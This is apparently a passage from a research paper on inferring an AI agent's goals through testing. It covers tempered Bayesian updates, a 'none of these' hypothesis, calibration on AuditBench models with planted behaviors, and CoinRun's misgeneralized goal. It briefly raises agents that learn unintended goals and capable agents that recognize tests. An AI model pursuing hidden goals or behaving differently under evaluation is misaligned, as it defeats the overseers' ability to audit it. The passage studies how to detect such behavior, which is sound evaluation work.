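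The main advantage of this approach is that the evaluator does not need separate formulas for correlated runs, adaptive test choices and the usual errors in the noise model. These all occur in the calibration runs, so they affect the chosen η. The evaluator can also use the same agents to compare a bounded loss with the log-loss, or to compare rules for choosing tests.

The collection has to be fairly large. Even if none of 56 agents produced false certainty, the true rate could be as high as 5.2%, at the 95% confidence level. AuditBench contains 56 language models with planted behaviors, so it is a plausible starting point for language models. But models that share a planted behavior or a training method are likely to fail together, so they provide less evidence than 56 unrelated ones. An evaluator who tries many learning rates should also choose η on some of the agents and check the error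 rate on the others, because the value that looks best will look that way partly by luck.

Evaluators also have trouble being sure which goal an agent has learned. The first CoinRun agents were rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run right. An evaluator who labeled them "seek the coin" would have deleted the wrong goal from the list and calibrated on false labels. The trainers would need to vary the training levels enough to separate the likely goals, and confirm the result with far more tests than an ordinary evaluation allows.

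Even a well-calibrated η may not transfer to the next agent. A goal planted on purpose may show more plainly in behavior than one an agent picked up by accident. A more capable agent may recognize tests that the calibration agents did not. The deleted goals may also have closer substitutes on the list than the goal the evaluator has failed to imagine. The evaluator can examine this last problem by deleting the true goal and every goal that resembles it, then seeing how much η has to fall.

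### Adding "none of these"

The strongest objection to tempering is that no learning rate can add the true goal to the list of candidates if it is missing. Tempering then only delays the wrong answer, so the evaluator needs a longer list or an entry for "none of these".

Adding a "none of these" entry works well in the last example. Suppose this entry gives the action a probability of 0.5, and all three entries start out equally likely. If the agent takes the action half the time, then with η = 1 the chance that either listed goal ever reaches 99% is at most 2/99, or about 2%, by Ville's inequality. That is as good as tempering with η = 0.4, and the evaluator comes to favor the correct conclusion instead of remaining undecided. But confirming a listed goal takes longer, roughly 35 tests on average compared with 22 for tempering, because 0.75 is harder to distinguish from 0.5 than from 0.25.

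The entry works so well because the agent does exactly what the entry predicts. If an unlisted goal makes the agent act 70% of the time, a listed goal that predicts 75% fits much better than a prediction of 50%, so the evaluator wrongly becomes certain of the listed goal.

Bobu and colleagues saw both outcomes with a robot arm that learned from demonstrations, where a low β under every objective indicated that none of the listed objectives fit. Twelve people moved a cup while keeping it away from a laptop, an objective on the robot's list. In 10 of the 12 demonstrations, the robot gave that objective a high probability with a high β. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, β was low for every objective. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded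 that the person was trying to avoid the laptop.

The detector was still useful. In a separate experiment, 12 people corrected the robot while it moved, and the robot either estimated β or kept it fixed. When the list did not contain what people wanted, the robot ended up closer to the desired movement by estimating β than by keeping it fixed (p = 0.001), but the two versions did about equally well when the list did contain it.

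An evaluator can make "none of these" more flexible by allowing the agent any rate in any scenario under that entry, with all rates equally likely beforehand. Suppose the agent should act in 75% of runs under a listed goal, but it acts in 5 of 20. The probability of that count is 1/21 under "none of these" and about 3 in a million under the listed goal, so the odds move toward "none of these" by a factor of about 14,000. That factor assumes independent runs. If the listed goal's rate can vary between scenarios, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs in the same scenario, the factor is only 2.7 for one scenario and about 150 for five such scenarios together. An evaluator who allows for unexplained differences between scenarios therefore needs several scenarios to show that a goal is wrong.

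A longer list of goals also has drawbacks. Bobu and colleagues note that even a complex set of objectives may omit something a person wants, and that repeatedly expanding the set to fit new data risks overfitting. A longer list is also more likely to contain a goal that happens to fit the agent's behavior, so it may take many varied tests to reveal a gap in the list.

The best reply to the objection is that tempering lets the evaluator run more tests, and more varied ones, before reaching a verdict. Suppose the evaluator adds one randomly drawn test for every two goal tests, and each random test has a one in ten chance of exposing the missing goal. If the evaluator reaches 99% confidence after 10 goal tests, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the 5 random tests has exposed the goal. If tempering delays the verdict until 22 goal tests, the chance rises to 69% because there are 11 random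 tests.

An evaluator could get the same benefit by withholding a verdict until it has run 11 random tests. Tempering also leaves trailing goals with enough probability to influence the choice of tests, which makes the adaptively chosen tests more varied. But without random tests or some other check on the fit, the delay may achieve nothing, because the evaluator could use it to repeat tests that distinguish between the listed goals without revealing the one missing from the list.

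Tempering can also make a "none of these" entry less able to detect a missing goal. If the evaluator tempers every entry with η = 0.4, the log evidence for a missing goal shrinks by 60%. It is better to compare the listed goals using the tempered posterior and check their fit separately with untempered predictions. The fit check should still allow for correlated runs, or ordinary variation between scenarios will look like a missing goal.
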